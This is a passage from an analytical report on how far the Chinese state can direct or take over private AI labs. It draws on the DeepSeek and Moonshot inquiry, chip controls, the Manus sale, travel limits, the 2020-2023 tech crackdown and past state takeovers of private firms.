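The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* broke the news of the inquiry, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The CAC summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The prompts allegedly contained names, email addresses and company information. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, relayed that CAC staff had visited both offices to question executives, and that officials feared the leaks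 had exposed military, police and corporate data. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that other Chinese AI companies had started their own audits.

Regulators had not decided on a penalty by 22 September, and no outcome appears to have become public by early December. The inquiry does not seem to have delayed either lab. In October Moonshot released a new model, and state investors put money into DeepSeek.

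Beijing was defending the same companies abroad. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the commerce ministry rejected American accusations of distillation and argued that the technique was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). This doesn't conflict with the CAC's reported concern, which was about Chinese data reaching an American company, not a Chinese lab copying an American model.

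The timing of the reported inquiry is some evidence of how closely officials watch the labs. Most of the alleged relaying took place between May and July, but the inquiry followed an American company's publication in September. US agencies have suggested that Beijing may have known about the distillation. If it did not know that users' data was going to Anthropic, it lacked an important fact about two of its leading labs and could not have intervened.

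### Chips and computing power

Officials are most likely to get a lab to do something by controlling its chip supply, because the lab always needs computing power and they can attach conditions to it. Beijing has steered purchases of Nvidia's chips largely through private guidance to companies, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally allowed several companies, including DeepSeek, to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200.

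The changes reflect two conflicting aims. Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers, but it also wants Chinese labs to keep up with American ones, and Nvidia's chips are better for training. Approving purchases case by case lets officials pursue both. For example, they could allow Lantern to buy 10,000 Nvidia chips if it also bought 10,000 from Huawei and adapted its software to them. Officials would then be making Lantern do costly work it had not chosen, without changing who owns it.

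Registration could give officials another way to ask about hardware. A 2024 safety document for generative AI requires an assessment of the supply chain behind a model's hardware, as CSET points out in its translation. A regulator might use the requirement to question a lab's dependence on foreign chips, though there is no known case of this.

The state also supplies computing power, mostly through incentives. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), the city offers vouchers to companies that rent computing power from an unrelated provider to develop models. Providers can apply on their customers' behalf through a platform the city uses to coordinate and allocate computing power. The city also subsidizes payments for other companies' models and for training data.

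A voucher gives Shanghai some influence over a small startup that could not otherwise afford to train a model, but much less over ByteDance or Alibaba, which have large data centres of their own. Companies can also decline a subsidy, so a city would need a stronger measure to get a lab to share its chips.

Better Chinese chips would make the country's AI labs easier for the central government to direct. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which is designed to link up to 8,192 of the company's Ascend 950 chips into one computer. Labs can get access to Nvidia chips through smugglers or foreign data centres, where Beijing's control is weak. They would find it much harder to get large Huawei systems without the approval of a Chinese supplier that depends on the government's goodwill.

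However, controlling the supply of new chips works slowly. If Beijing refused a lab more chips, the lab could keep training for some time on the ones it already owned. None of the measures reported so far involved taking installed chips from a private lab. To act quickly, the government would have to order the lab to lend its chips to someone else, which goes well beyond rationing.

### The sale of Manus

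Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but the Chinese government still intervened when Meta tried to buy it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Meta acquires Manus for a reported $2 billion |
| January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will check whether the deal broke rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment |
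| April 2026 | The NDRC announces that a foreign investment security review has prohibited the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |
| June 2026 | Meta has cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus |
| August 2026 | Manus says it will operate independently again |

The dates come from China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), except for the June entry, which comes from Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Because of the separation, Manus planned to delete data that some users had created since the sale, and told them to back it up on 23 August and restore it two days later.

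The government based the order on China's foreign investment security review, which lets it prohibit foreign investments it considers a threat to national security. The commerce ministry had raised different rules in January, so officials seem to have had several legal routes. China Daily does not report what threat the review found.

Applying the review to this deal was hard to justify, because Meta is American and Manus was based in Singapore. Officials probably gave more weight to where Manus's technology and engineers came from than to where the company was based. Meta also had reasons to comply that had little to do with Singaporean law, such as the large sums that Chinese exporters spend on its advertising.

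The order reversed a deal that had already closed, which was a very strong use of Beijing's power to stop deals. Chinese founders now know that moving abroad may not let them sell to an American company, and investors may pay less for a stake in a company with fewer possible buyers. But Manus remained privately owned, and there is no public sign that officials then told it what to build.

The power to block foreign sales gives Beijing little leverage over a founder who does not want to sell. Beijing could use it to keep a lab like DeepSeek Chinese, but not to make the lab work on a national project.

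### Who may leave the country

In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities were requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. The restrictions had begun at the start of the year, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian site that summarized Bloomberg's reporting.

*中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) notes that China already restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies. Officials now restrict travel by some employees of private labs in much the same way.

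On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel, even for a short trip. Two of its unnamed sources said that agencies had already informed several specialists, and the government reportedly planned to add more people to the list over time. Nobody outside the government appears to know how many people are on it or how often officials refuse a request.

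The State Council's public exit rules, which took effect on 15 September, are separate from these approvals. They allow officials to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken the regulations on importing and exporting technology. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). If Beijing adopts its draft export controls on AI, the technology regulations could cover more of a lab's ordinary work. An engineer who helped a foreign customer install a listed model without registration might then risk an exit ban.

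Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that officials can define such offences loosely, and that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only from actual cases. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the rules a refinement of existing regulations. Exit bans were already becoming much more common. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, which counted some 136,000 court verdicts imposing such bans in 2025, after a tenfold rise in five years. These verdicts came from court cases of all kinds, so they show little about how officials treat AI researchers.

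Travel limits cannot make researchers work well, and they may lead researchers to leave China earlier. Bloomberg suggested that specialists with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving at the start of their careers, before they become important enough for the limits to apply to them.

The travel limits could still help officials get their way on other matters. A founder whose children need permission to study or travel abroad has a personal reason to agree when an official asks for early access to a model. No report describes such a bargain, but officials would not need to propose one openly.

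To run the travel approvals, officials have to decide which people matter most in each lab. The government would need such a list even if it only wanted to prevent a brain drain, but it could also use the list to move those researchers into a state project.

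## The crackdown on technology companies, 2020 to 2023

Beijing has used powers like these against its largest private companies. Between November 2020 and July 2023, officials stopped what would have been the world's biggest share sale, removed a leading app from stores, imposed record fines and banned profit-making in an entire industry. They did nearly all of this without buying any part of the companies. The campaign is the best available test of whether the state can control powerful firms it does not own, although none of its targets was close to building AGI.

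### The halt of Ant's share sale

Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment app Alipay, planned to raise about $35 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Its expected valuation of roughly $310 billion would have made it worth more than any of China's four big state-owned banks (McGregor, 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*). On 2 November, nine days after Jack Ma criticized financial regulation in a speech, the central bank and three other regulators summoned him to a joint meeting (Fortune, 2020). The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

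The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing. It cites the regulators' summons and a change in the rules for financial technology, both of which officials had created. The exchange did not need a court or regulator to find that Ant had broken a law.

Many Western accounts treated the halt as punishment for the speech, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally made the decision. Angela Huyue Zhang, the law professor behind the platform theory, gives more weight to the central bank's concerns. In a 2024 interview with The Wire China, Zhang said the bank had been tightening its oversight of financial technology since 2018. It worried that Ant arranged consumer loans with state banks' money while bearing little of the risk, and that it would have to rescue Ant if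 the loans went bad. Ant hurried to list while new rules were still in draft. The two explanations are compatible, since the regulators could have had good reasons to act and the speech could have determined the timing.

### Alibaba, Didi, tutoring and games

On 10 April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan ($2.79 billion) for making merchants deal exclusively with its shopping platforms. The fine equalled 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021). Alibaba gave up its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing, so the case ended four days after the regulator presented its charges (Wolters Kluwer, *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*). The company then thanked the regulator. It could easily have afforded to fight, but presumably expected that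 fighting would do it more harm than the fine.

Regulators had asked Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, to put its New York listing on hold, according to Rappler, but it went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review. It barred Didi from signing up new users and soon ordered app stores to remove 25 of its apps. Didi's shares fell by as much as 30% before trading opened on 6 July, a loss of about $22 billion, according to Fortune's *Investors wipe $22 billion from Didi’s market cap as shares plunge* (2021). In May 2022, shareholders voted to leave the New York exchange. By then the company had lost $60 billion in value, according to Feng's *Didi shareholders give green light for New York delisting*.

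In July 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. In its official explanation, translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022), the CAC accused Didi of mishandling 64.7 billion pieces of personal information over seven years and of "feigning compliance" with regulators. It also alleged threats to national security but kept the details secret. Two of the three data laws it cited had taken effect only after the review began. The CAC said Didi had kept breaking them, but a company under such a review cannot know in advance which rules it will be judged by.

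The harshest measure hit private tutoring. In July 2021, the Party and the State Council ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit, stopped them from raising money on stock markets and barred foreign investors from owning them. They aimed to reduce the pressure on pupils and the cost to parents. New Oriental, one of the biggest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people and later made much of its money by selling groceries on livestreams. Its shareholders lost most of their investment, as they might in an expropriation, but the state did not take ownership of the company.

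Games companies were treated less harshly. From September 2021, they could let under-18s play online only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, for one hour each evening. The regulator also approved no new games between that summer and April 2022. Tencent and NetEase lost revenue and had to enforce the time limit themselves by checking players' identities.

### What the state acquired from Ant

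Ant's case lasted longest and came closest to absorption by the state. Regulators told the company to follow the same capital and borrowing rules as a bank and to move its two lending businesses, Huabei and Jiebei, into a licensed consumer finance company. They also wanted to end Ma's control.

Ma had controlled Ant through an agreement with the other owners of a consulting firm. He owned only 34% of the firm, but the agreement gave him the final say over how it voted the 53.46% of Ant held by two partnerships. In January 2023, he and the other owners ended the agreement and put each partnership under a separate managing firm with five equal owners. Ma now owns a fifth of the firm that votes 31.04% of Ant's shares. Global Times' *Ant Group optimizes corporate structure as Jack Ma's voting share drops* puts his share of the votes at 6.208%, a fifth of 31.04%.

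The state did not receive the votes that Ma lost. Ma and nine other people, including representatives of Ant's managers and employees, own the two managing firms. Nobody's economic interest changed, and no shareholder, including Alibaba, gained control, according to Alibaba Group's *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders’ Voting Structure* (2023). Officials could use the change at Ant as a model for weakening Liang Wenfeng, who controls the votes of DeepSeek's investor partnerships through a similar managing firm. It would work less well on Liang, who would still have about 67% of the votes through shares held outside the partnerships.

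State bodies did enter two businesses below Ant Group:

| Business | State-linked shareholders | Ant's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chongqing Ant Consumer Finance, which makes the loans | A Hangzhou government company: 10%, for 1.85 billion yuan; a Chongqing government company: no more than 10% | 50% |
| Qiantang Credit Rating, which scores borrowers | Zhejiang Tourism Investment Group: 35%; two other state-backed companies: smaller stakes | 35% |

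The consumer finance stakes date from late 2022 and could have been larger. A year earlier, China Cinda, a state company that manages bad debts, had agreed to pay 6 billion yuan for 20% of the unit, which together with a subsidiary's 4% would have made it the second-largest shareholder, according to Reuters' *Ant's consumer finance unit to boost its capital to $4.7 bln*. Cinda then withdrew, and the capital increase was less than half the planned size, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The Hangzhou company's money went into the unit as new capital, which it needed to keep lending under the new rules. Ant kept half the shares, so the other shareholders could together block its proposals but not outvote it.

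The credit-scoring venture gave the state a stronger position. When the central bank accepted the venture's application in November 2021, the state-backed partners together owned more of it than Ant did (Euronews 2021). The central bank granted the licence only in November 2024. Information about borrowers was one of Ant's most valuable assets, and regulators had moved credit scoring into a company that Ant did not control. They could treat an AI lab similarly. Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot maker, might keep its owners but have to offer its most powerful model through a joint venture in which a state partner held the larger stake. That would come much closer to nationalization than anything the state did to Ant Group itself.

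On 7 July 2023, regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income. China Daily reported a further fine of 2.99 billion yuan for Tencent's payment business. The regulators said they were moving from a rectification campaign to "normalised supervision", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). The next day Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at $78.5 billion, about 72% less than the $280 billion valuation that Fortune (2023) gives for the cancelled listing. Tougher capital rules had made the lending business less profitable, but investors had also lowered their valuations of Chinese technology companies in general.

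### What the campaign cost

Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* puts the loss of market value at more than $1 trillion. That figure overstates the cost to China in one respect, because some of the shareholders' loss was future profit from merchants and borrowers, who may now pay less. It also includes the effects of pandemic lockdowns, rising American interest rates and the threat that the United States would expel Chinese companies from its exchanges.

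Venture capital investment in Chinese startups still rose in 2021, by about 50% to a record $130.6 billion, according to Preqin figures reported by the South China Morning Post. Money was moving out of internet companies and into chips, biotechnology and other fields the government favoured. MacroPolo (2024) examined more than 5,600 investments by 40 leading private venture firms and found that they made 46% fewer deals in 2022 and 2023 than in the previous two years, worth 54% less. MacroPolo links the slowdown to the crackdown, but the lockdowns and the property slump came at the same time.

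*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and two colleagues, tries to isolate the effect of the antitrust guidelines for internet platforms that China adopted in February 2021. It uses the same difference-in-differences method that Li used for state shareholders, comparing changes in venture investment and startup numbers in the affected markets with changes elsewhere. The effects of lockdowns or a weak economy should largely cancel out if they hurt both groups equally.

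Venture investment in the affected markets fell relative to the others, and fewer startups entered. Rong and colleagues note that regulators usually hope restraining large platforms will make room for newcomers. Zhang saw the same failure in the wider campaign, in which Alibaba and Didi lost only a little market share while new data rules burdened small companies most.

The study is good evidence that the rules discouraged entrepreneurs, but it cannot measure the economic damage from the whole campaign. Platform companies faced other pressure in 2021, including the Didi case, so the comparison may attribute some of the resulting damage to the guidelines. If investors moved their money from platforms to the comparison markets, the gap would also be bigger than the loss to the economy. Beijing may have counted such a move as a success. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2021) says the campaign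 gave the government leverage to push technology companies towards advanced technology and away from foreign stock markets.

### Why regulation swung from lax to harsh and back

Zhang argues that the Party had legitimate reasons to act in each case, and rejects the common view that it launched the campaign as an assault on private business. She attributes the sudden change to the incentives of top leaders, regulators, companies and the public.

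China's leaders have little time for the details of regulation, so they set a direction and leave the rest to specialized agencies, whose officials depend on their superiors for promotion. In 2015, the leaders wanted growth, and the government adopted "Internet Plus", a plan first proposed by Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, to spread digital technology through traditional industries. An agency that acted harshly against Alibaba could have seemed to oppose the leadership, so regulators did little even when rivals complained. The companies protected themselves further by taking investment from state funds and politically connected families, and by playing agencies off against each other. Censorship limited complaints from the public. The leaders therefore learned about problems only once those problems looked like a crisis.

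When the leaders signalled a change in late 2020, severity became the safest choice for officials. Each agency wanted to prove its loyalty and expand its authority before another agency did. Courts rarely restrain Chinese regulators, and companies rarely fight them. Zhang compares the result to "bang-bang control", the engineering term for a device that switches between two extremes, like a heater that is either fully on or off. Economic damage eventually leads the leaders to signal relief, and officials then become afraid to act at all.

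A mistake by the video games regulator illustrates the last stage. In December 2023, it published draft limits on players' spending. Zhang thinks it mainly wanted to finish them before the end of the year. Tencent's shares fell about 12% in a day and NetEase's about 25%. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website a month later.

This account explains well why so many agencies acted at once and why nobody seemed to add up the total damage. It explains the order on tutoring less well, because that came from the top of the Party and government, not from an overeager agency. It also does not predict how serious a problem must become before the leaders step in. The central bank's good reasons for restraining Ant do not rule out a wish to weaken a powerful businessman.

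Applying the theory to AI in April 2024, Zhang thought the industry was at the start of the same cycle and that regulators were highly unlikely to take very aggressive action against large AI companies. This forecast has held up fairly well. By late 2026 the NDRC had undone the sale of Manus and the CAC had reportedly questioned executives at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but no frontier lab is known to have faced a penalty like Didi's. These actions could still be an early sign that the cycle is turning.

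### The retreat and the 2025 meeting

By January 2023, Beijing was trying to win investors back. Vice Premier Liu He promised support for the private sector at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the CAC let Didi sign up new users again. Laura He's analysis *China still wants to control Big Tech* quotes Brock Silvers, an investor in Hong Kong, who described the change as "a concession to economic reality" rather than a change of heart. The state was still taking special management shares in internet companies that month.

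The clearest sign of reconciliation came on 17 February 2025, when Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them it was a good time for private business to show what it could do. Jack Ma sat in the front row. Pony Ma also attended, as did Liang Wenfeng, whose company, DeepSeek, had released R1 only weeks earlier. The guest list was also a way of ranking companies. Baidu's shares fell after its founder, Robin Li, did not appear.

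Beijing's tone changed much more than its rules. Ma did not regain the voting rights he had lost, school tutoring stayed non-profit and the time limits on games remained. Ant recovered some freedom to raise money. Its international business announced a funding round of about $1.2 billion in July 2026, according to the business magazine Caijing, which also reported that Ant had spent nearly 80 billion yuan on technology between 2023 and 2025. Some of that went into AI, and Ant, one of the campaign's main targets, is now an AI developer. CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return* describes the company's Ling family of models.

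### How the three views read the campaign

The campaign best supports the view that Beijing can direct companies without owning them. Alibaba did not contest its fine, Didi delisted from the New York Stock Exchange and Ma gave up control of Ant, all without a state takeover. Officials also got companies to take costly steps they had not chosen, which is harder than blocking a sale. Ant rebuilt its lending business and put in billions of yuan of new capital. In 2021, Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to "common prosperity", Xi's programme for reducing inequality.

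Didi does not fit this view well, however. Regulators asked the company to wait, but it listed its shares anyway, and they could only punish it afterwards. That delay cost investors money, but if a lab ignored a request not to publish a dangerous model, punishment would come too late. Officials also did a lot of damage they had not intended, so the campaign is better evidence that they can subdue a company than that they can guide one precisely.

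The campaign does little to support the takeover view. Supporters can point out that officials stopped Ant on its way to becoming more valuable than the biggest state banks, even though this embarrassed China's stock markets and frightened investors, and that a founder with AGI would be a far greater threat than Ma. But when Ma lost control, the Party let the votes pass to managers and employees, and a state company turned down a fifth of the lending unit. In September 2021, Bloomberg reported that Beijing's city government had proposed an investment that would put Didi under state control. Didi denied the report, and no such deal followed, even after the share price collapsed and a stake would have been cheap. Supporters can reasonably reply that neither payments nor taxis are worth owning in the way AGI would be, but that would only explain why the state held back in these cases, not show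 that it would take over a company with AGI.

The retreat matters most to those who expect the labs to stay private. Beijing backed off when growth weakened, and two years later Xi was encouraging the same entrepreneurs. But Beijing had kept up the pressure for more than two years while investors lost enormous sums, and it relented only after its main targets had given in. The tutoring companies never got their old business back. Economic need seems to have limited the length of the campaign but not to have protected any particular company.

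### Why AI labs are different

The CAC kept Didi from adding new users for about 18 months, yet Didi remained China's leading ride-hailing company. A large ride-hailing platform can survive a long punishment because its existing drivers and passengers keep each other on it. But if officials stopped a frontier lab from training new models for 18 months, it would fall several generations behind and its researchers would probably leave. A founder therefore has more reason to fear such a ban, but a government that wants the lab to succeed has less reason to impose one.

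The platforms had also angered many people. Merchants resented Alibaba's exclusive contracts, and parents resented the cost of tutoring. Zhang notes that the government won popular support by pressing platforms to treat small merchants, drivers and couriers better. Few people in China have similar complaints about DeepSeek or Moonshot, though that could change if AI put large numbers of office workers out of work.

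Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance went through the campaign and have worked with the same regulators for years. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, the year the campaign ended, so their founders know its penalties mainly from what happened to others.

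## When the Chinese state has taken over private firms

During the crackdown on technology companies, officials changed what the companies did but mostly left their ownership alone. In other industries, the state has acquired companies through a political campaign, forced mergers, seizures and purchases. This is usually called *guojin mintui*, "the state advances, the private sector retreats", but the phrase covers much more than takeovers, so it is a poor guide to how often takeovers happen.

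### What the phrase means

China Policy's *state advances, private retreats* dates the phrase in its title to 2002 and describes it as a complaint by private entrepreneurs that state-owned enterprises (SOEs) were crowding them out. Cambridge University Press's *Advance of the State in China* says the phrase became popular after the 2008 financial crisis, when large central SOEs took over several well-known private companies. The phrase may have existed for some years before it became popular.

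Officials rejected the idea that the state was advancing. According to the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, they cited figures that gave private companies the larger share of output, profit and jobs. Most academics and journalists in the debate considered those figures unreliable and selective.

In September 2018, Wu Xiaoping, who claimed long experience in finance, revived the argument with an essay saying that private companies had largely finished their task of helping the state economy grow. *State Advances, Private Retreats* (Christensen 2019) describes how the essay spread widely and angered entrepreneurs. China's leaders soon promised unwavering support for private business.

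State-owned companies can also displace private ones without nationalization, as happened in property development. Of the 100 developers with the highest sales five years ago, 47 have since dropped out of the top 100. Most of the 47 were private and most of their replacements are state-owned, according to China Economic Review's *Half of China's property developers drop from top 100 list*. Many private developers ran out of money, and buyers turned to state-owned ones.

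### Buying out private industry in the 1950s

When the Party came to power in 1949, it confiscated businesses linked to the defeated Kuomintang government. It told other owners that they could continue for a fairly long time, because China was too poor to do without them. In 1953 it changed its mind and announced the "socialist transformation" of private industry and commerce, which became the state's largest takeover of private firms.

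Bennis So (2002), in *The Policy-Making and Political Economy of the Abolition of Private Ownership*, argues that the earlier promise was sincere. The government had begun placing orders with private factories to secure supplies, not to prepare for nationalization. It was wary of joint ventures, partly because owners might think it meant to take their companies. But state orders gradually replaced the market that private companies depended on, and the companies declined. Mao took the decline as evidence that state ownership was superior. The Party then rewrote its policy as if transformation had been the aim since 1949.

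By 1952, processing work and orders from the state accounted for 59.5% of private industry's output, according to *中国における定息について* (Miki, 1967), a Japanese study of how China paid the former owners. From 1953, owners received only about a quarter of profits, and the rest went to taxes, company reserves and benefits for workers. Before the state took over private factories, it therefore already controlled what they made and most of what they earned.

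The government planned to convert the remaining companies over two years, one industry at a time, but in January 1956 it approved all the conversions at once. In June, Vice Premier Chen Yun told legislators that every capitalist factory and shop outside a few frontier areas had become a joint state-private enterprise. He said in the same speech, published in his *Selected Works*, that many had merged into businesses too large to run well, and that the rush had broken links between workshops and the stores they supplied. The plan for 1956 left private businesses with 0.4% of industrial output, according to the CIA's *Industrial Organization and Planning in Communist China*.

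The State Council set the terms in rules issued on 8 February 1956. Officials and owners valued each company's assets, and the state made the final decision. The valuations excluded mines but included the equipment in them. Owners kept a legal claim to their share but could not sell it or decide how the company used it. In return they received fixed interest, initially between 1% and 6% a year and later a standard 5%.

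The owner of a factory valued at 100,000 yuan would have received 5,000 yuan a year. The payments were supposed to last seven years, but the government extended them and then stopped them in September 1966, during the Cultural Revolution. By then this owner would have collected a little over half of the official valuation, and the state never repaid the rest.

Private owners held 2.4 billion yuan of shares at the end of 1956 and received about 1.2 billion yuan in interest in the ten years after 1955. Miki calculates that they got back more than their shares were worth, but this total includes 1.7 billion yuan in profits from 1950 to 1955. It is misleading to count those profits as payment for the takeover, because they came from companies the owners still owned or partly owned.

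Most of the 1.14 million shareholders had little to lose. More than half had 2,000 yuan or less invested, which paid at most 100 yuan a year. Rong Yiren, at the other extreme, earned 2.4 million yuan a year from his stake in six textile mills, when a family of three could live on about 40 yuan a month. He became a vice mayor of Shanghai and in 1979 founded CITIC, the state investment group whose securities firm backed DeepSeek in 2026.

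The Party also needed the owners' skills. In Shanghai's pharmaceutical industry, 38.4% of them had a university education. Chen promised former owners secure jobs and said the government would not cut most of their salaries. A state that took over an AI lab would have the same reason to keep its founder and engineers. But factory owners in 1956 had no private competitor to join, because the state was taking over every company at the same time.

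In June 2026, Xinhua (2026) published an approving history of the campaign, which some commentators outside mainland China read as a warning to private business. Pekingnology's *Much Ado About Xinhua’s “Joint State-Private Ownership” Article* points out that the Xinhua article was part of a series on Party history and repeated the standard official account. It also cites the 2025 law promoting private business and Xi's statement that policy towards private business "cannot and will not change".

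Pekingnology is probably right about the article. Official promises are weaker evidence, because the Party was still reassuring capitalists not long before it reversed its policy in 1953. But the government was replacing markets with a planned economy at the time, and nothing similar is happening now.

### Oil, coal and steel

In the 2000s, provincial and local governments forced or pressured private companies to merge into larger, mostly state-owned ones. These governments took far more from the owners of natural resources than from the owner of a successful steelmaker.

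Local governments in northern Shaanxi, a poor region with small oil deposits, lacked the money and technology to drill, so from the late 1980s they invited private investors to do it. They issued licences, and by the end of 2000, 1,039 private investors had 4,473 wells, according to *Institution changes in oil exploitation in Northern Shaanxi*. After reports of waste and pollution in 2002, the central government ordered a clampdown on drilling, according to *Shaanxi Lawyers Threaten Nation's Largest Private Suit* (2004) by CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights and the rule of law in China.

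In May 2003, officials in Jingbian county confiscated about 1,600 wells and sent police to stop the owners from retaking them. Local governments across the region took roughly 4,000 wells, worth perhaps $850 million, and paid about $240 million for them, according to *Investor-State in China* (2012). *Court move undermines commitment to rule of law in China* (2009) gives a lower payment of 1.3 billion yuan for wells that investors said were worth 7 billion. By these estimates, the owners received about 19% to 28% of the wells' value.

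Shaanxi's governor, Chen Deming, told reporters that the compensation was fair because it reflected the income owners had declared. If they had earned more, he said, they should prove it and pay the tax. Chen said only 10% had refused the offer, according to TIME. But investors had little chance to challenge the valuation, because the provincial high court would not hear their lawsuits and police detained their lawyer. CECC's *Court Sentences Shaanxi Investor Feng Bingxian to Three Years* reports that in January 2006 a court sentenced Feng, one of the investors' leaders, to three years in prison.

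The local oil companies merged in 2005 into Yanchang Petroleum, a group owned by the province. The wells were profitable and their owners had not caused a national scandal, so even a healthy business can be taken over. The same governments that had invited the investors in later took the wells. An AI lab therefore cannot assume that the city that helped it grow will keep protecting it once it becomes more valuable or Beijing changes its policy.

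Neighbouring Shanxi reorganized its coal industry in 2008 and 2009, after years of deadly accidents. The provincial government set a minimum size for mines, named the companies that could buy smaller ones and told the rest to sell or close. The number of mines fell from about 2,600 to just over 1,000. State groups did most of the buying, although private companies kept some mines and held shares in others. Safety was an argument for the reorganization, but an explosion at Tunlan, a large state-owned mine, killed 78 miners in February 2009.

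Shanxi based compensation on the fee an owner had paid the government for the coal. The buyer refunded the part of the fee that covered coal still in the ground and added 50% or 100%, depending on when the owner had paid. This hurt investors who had bought their mines from previous owners at much higher market prices. But coal prices collapsed a few years later, leaving the state groups deep in debt, so some owners who had sold unwillingly avoided heavy losses.

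Rizhao Steel, in Shandong province, is a famous example of the advance of the state, though the takeover was never completed. The provincial government wanted to build one large steel group around state-owned Shandong Iron and Steel, which was losing money, while the privately owned Rizhao was profitable. Rizhao's founder, Du Shuanghua, resisted and moved some of the business into a company listed in Hong Kong. In September 2009 the two sides signed an agreement that would have given the state group 67% of a combined company and Du's side 33%.

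Although Du had signed away control, his company stayed private, and Shandong Iron and Steel eventually built its own plant in Rizhao. A determined founder could therefore outlast a provincial government. Outlasting the central government would be harder, because it could stop a lab's sales or travel anywhere in the country.

### Seizures after scandal or financial trouble

The central government has been much firmer with private financial groups. It took control of three of China's most aggressive deal-makers after 2017, though not all of the businesses ended up in state hands.

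| Group | Legal route | What the old owners got | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang, an insurer (2018) | The insurance regulator took control under the Insurance Law | Private shareholders lost their stakes | An insurance rescue fund took 98%; a new company, Dajia, took over the main insurance businesses |
| Nine financial institutions linked to the Tomorrow group (2020) | Financial regulators took control, initially for one year | Tomorrow lost control of its financial empire | State-backed companies took over most of the large businesses; the private carmaker BYD bought one insurer |
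| HNA, an airline and property group (2020–21) | A team led by Hainan province stepped in, followed by a court-supervised bankruptcy | The court-approved plan cancelled the old shareholders' interests | Fangda, a private company, bought the airlines; a Hainan state company took the airports |

Anbang had sold savings products that promised high returns and spent the money on assets such as New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel. After the takeover, the rescue fund put in 60.8 billion yuan. This money replaced capital that the regulator said shareholders had paid in improperly, so Anbang's registered capital stayed at 61.9 billion yuan and the fund came to own 98% of the company without buying anyone's shares.

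Regulators in many countries can take over a failing bank or insurer because its collapse would hurt savers and could spread to other institutions. An AI lab holds no savings, and its failure would cost its investors money but would not start a run on banks. China's seizures of financial firms are therefore weak evidence about how Beijing would treat a lab.

The treatment of the founders is more relevant, because at both Anbang and the Tomorrow group the state removed the person in control before it dealt with the ownership. Authorities detained Wu Xiaohui, Anbang's chairman, in 2017, months before they took control of the company. Xiao Jianhua, who built the Tomorrow group, disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in January 2017, more than three years before regulators took over the nine institutions. Courts later sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison and Xiao to 13. This approach would suit a company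 like DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has nearly all the votes, though he is not known to face any similar accusation.

When the state seizes a business to contain a crisis, it does not necessarily want to keep it. HNA's airlines went to a private company because officials wanted a buyer that could run them, and BYD's purchase of an insurer was similar. But Beijing would have little reason to sell an AI lab it had seized for its technology.

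### Rescue purchases from 2018

Most of the private companies that came under state control after 2018 did so through a sale. Many founders of listed companies had borrowed against their own shares. If a founder pledged shares worth 1 billion yuan for a loan of 500 million and the share price then halved, the lender could demand more security or sell the shares. When the market fell in 2018, many founders were in this position at once, and state investors were among the few buyers with money.

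Government policy had helped cause the problem. Officials had forced private companies to cut production or close for failing to meet new environmental and capacity standards. They had also tightened credit and restricted the informal lenders that smaller private companies relied on, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Caixin's *Why Some Fear China’s Private Sector Is Retreating* (2018) reported widespread fear that the state would replace or take over struggling private companies as growth slowed. Beijing's policies weakened the sellers and left state investors in a position to benefit, though there is little sign that it tightened credit in order to buy private companies.

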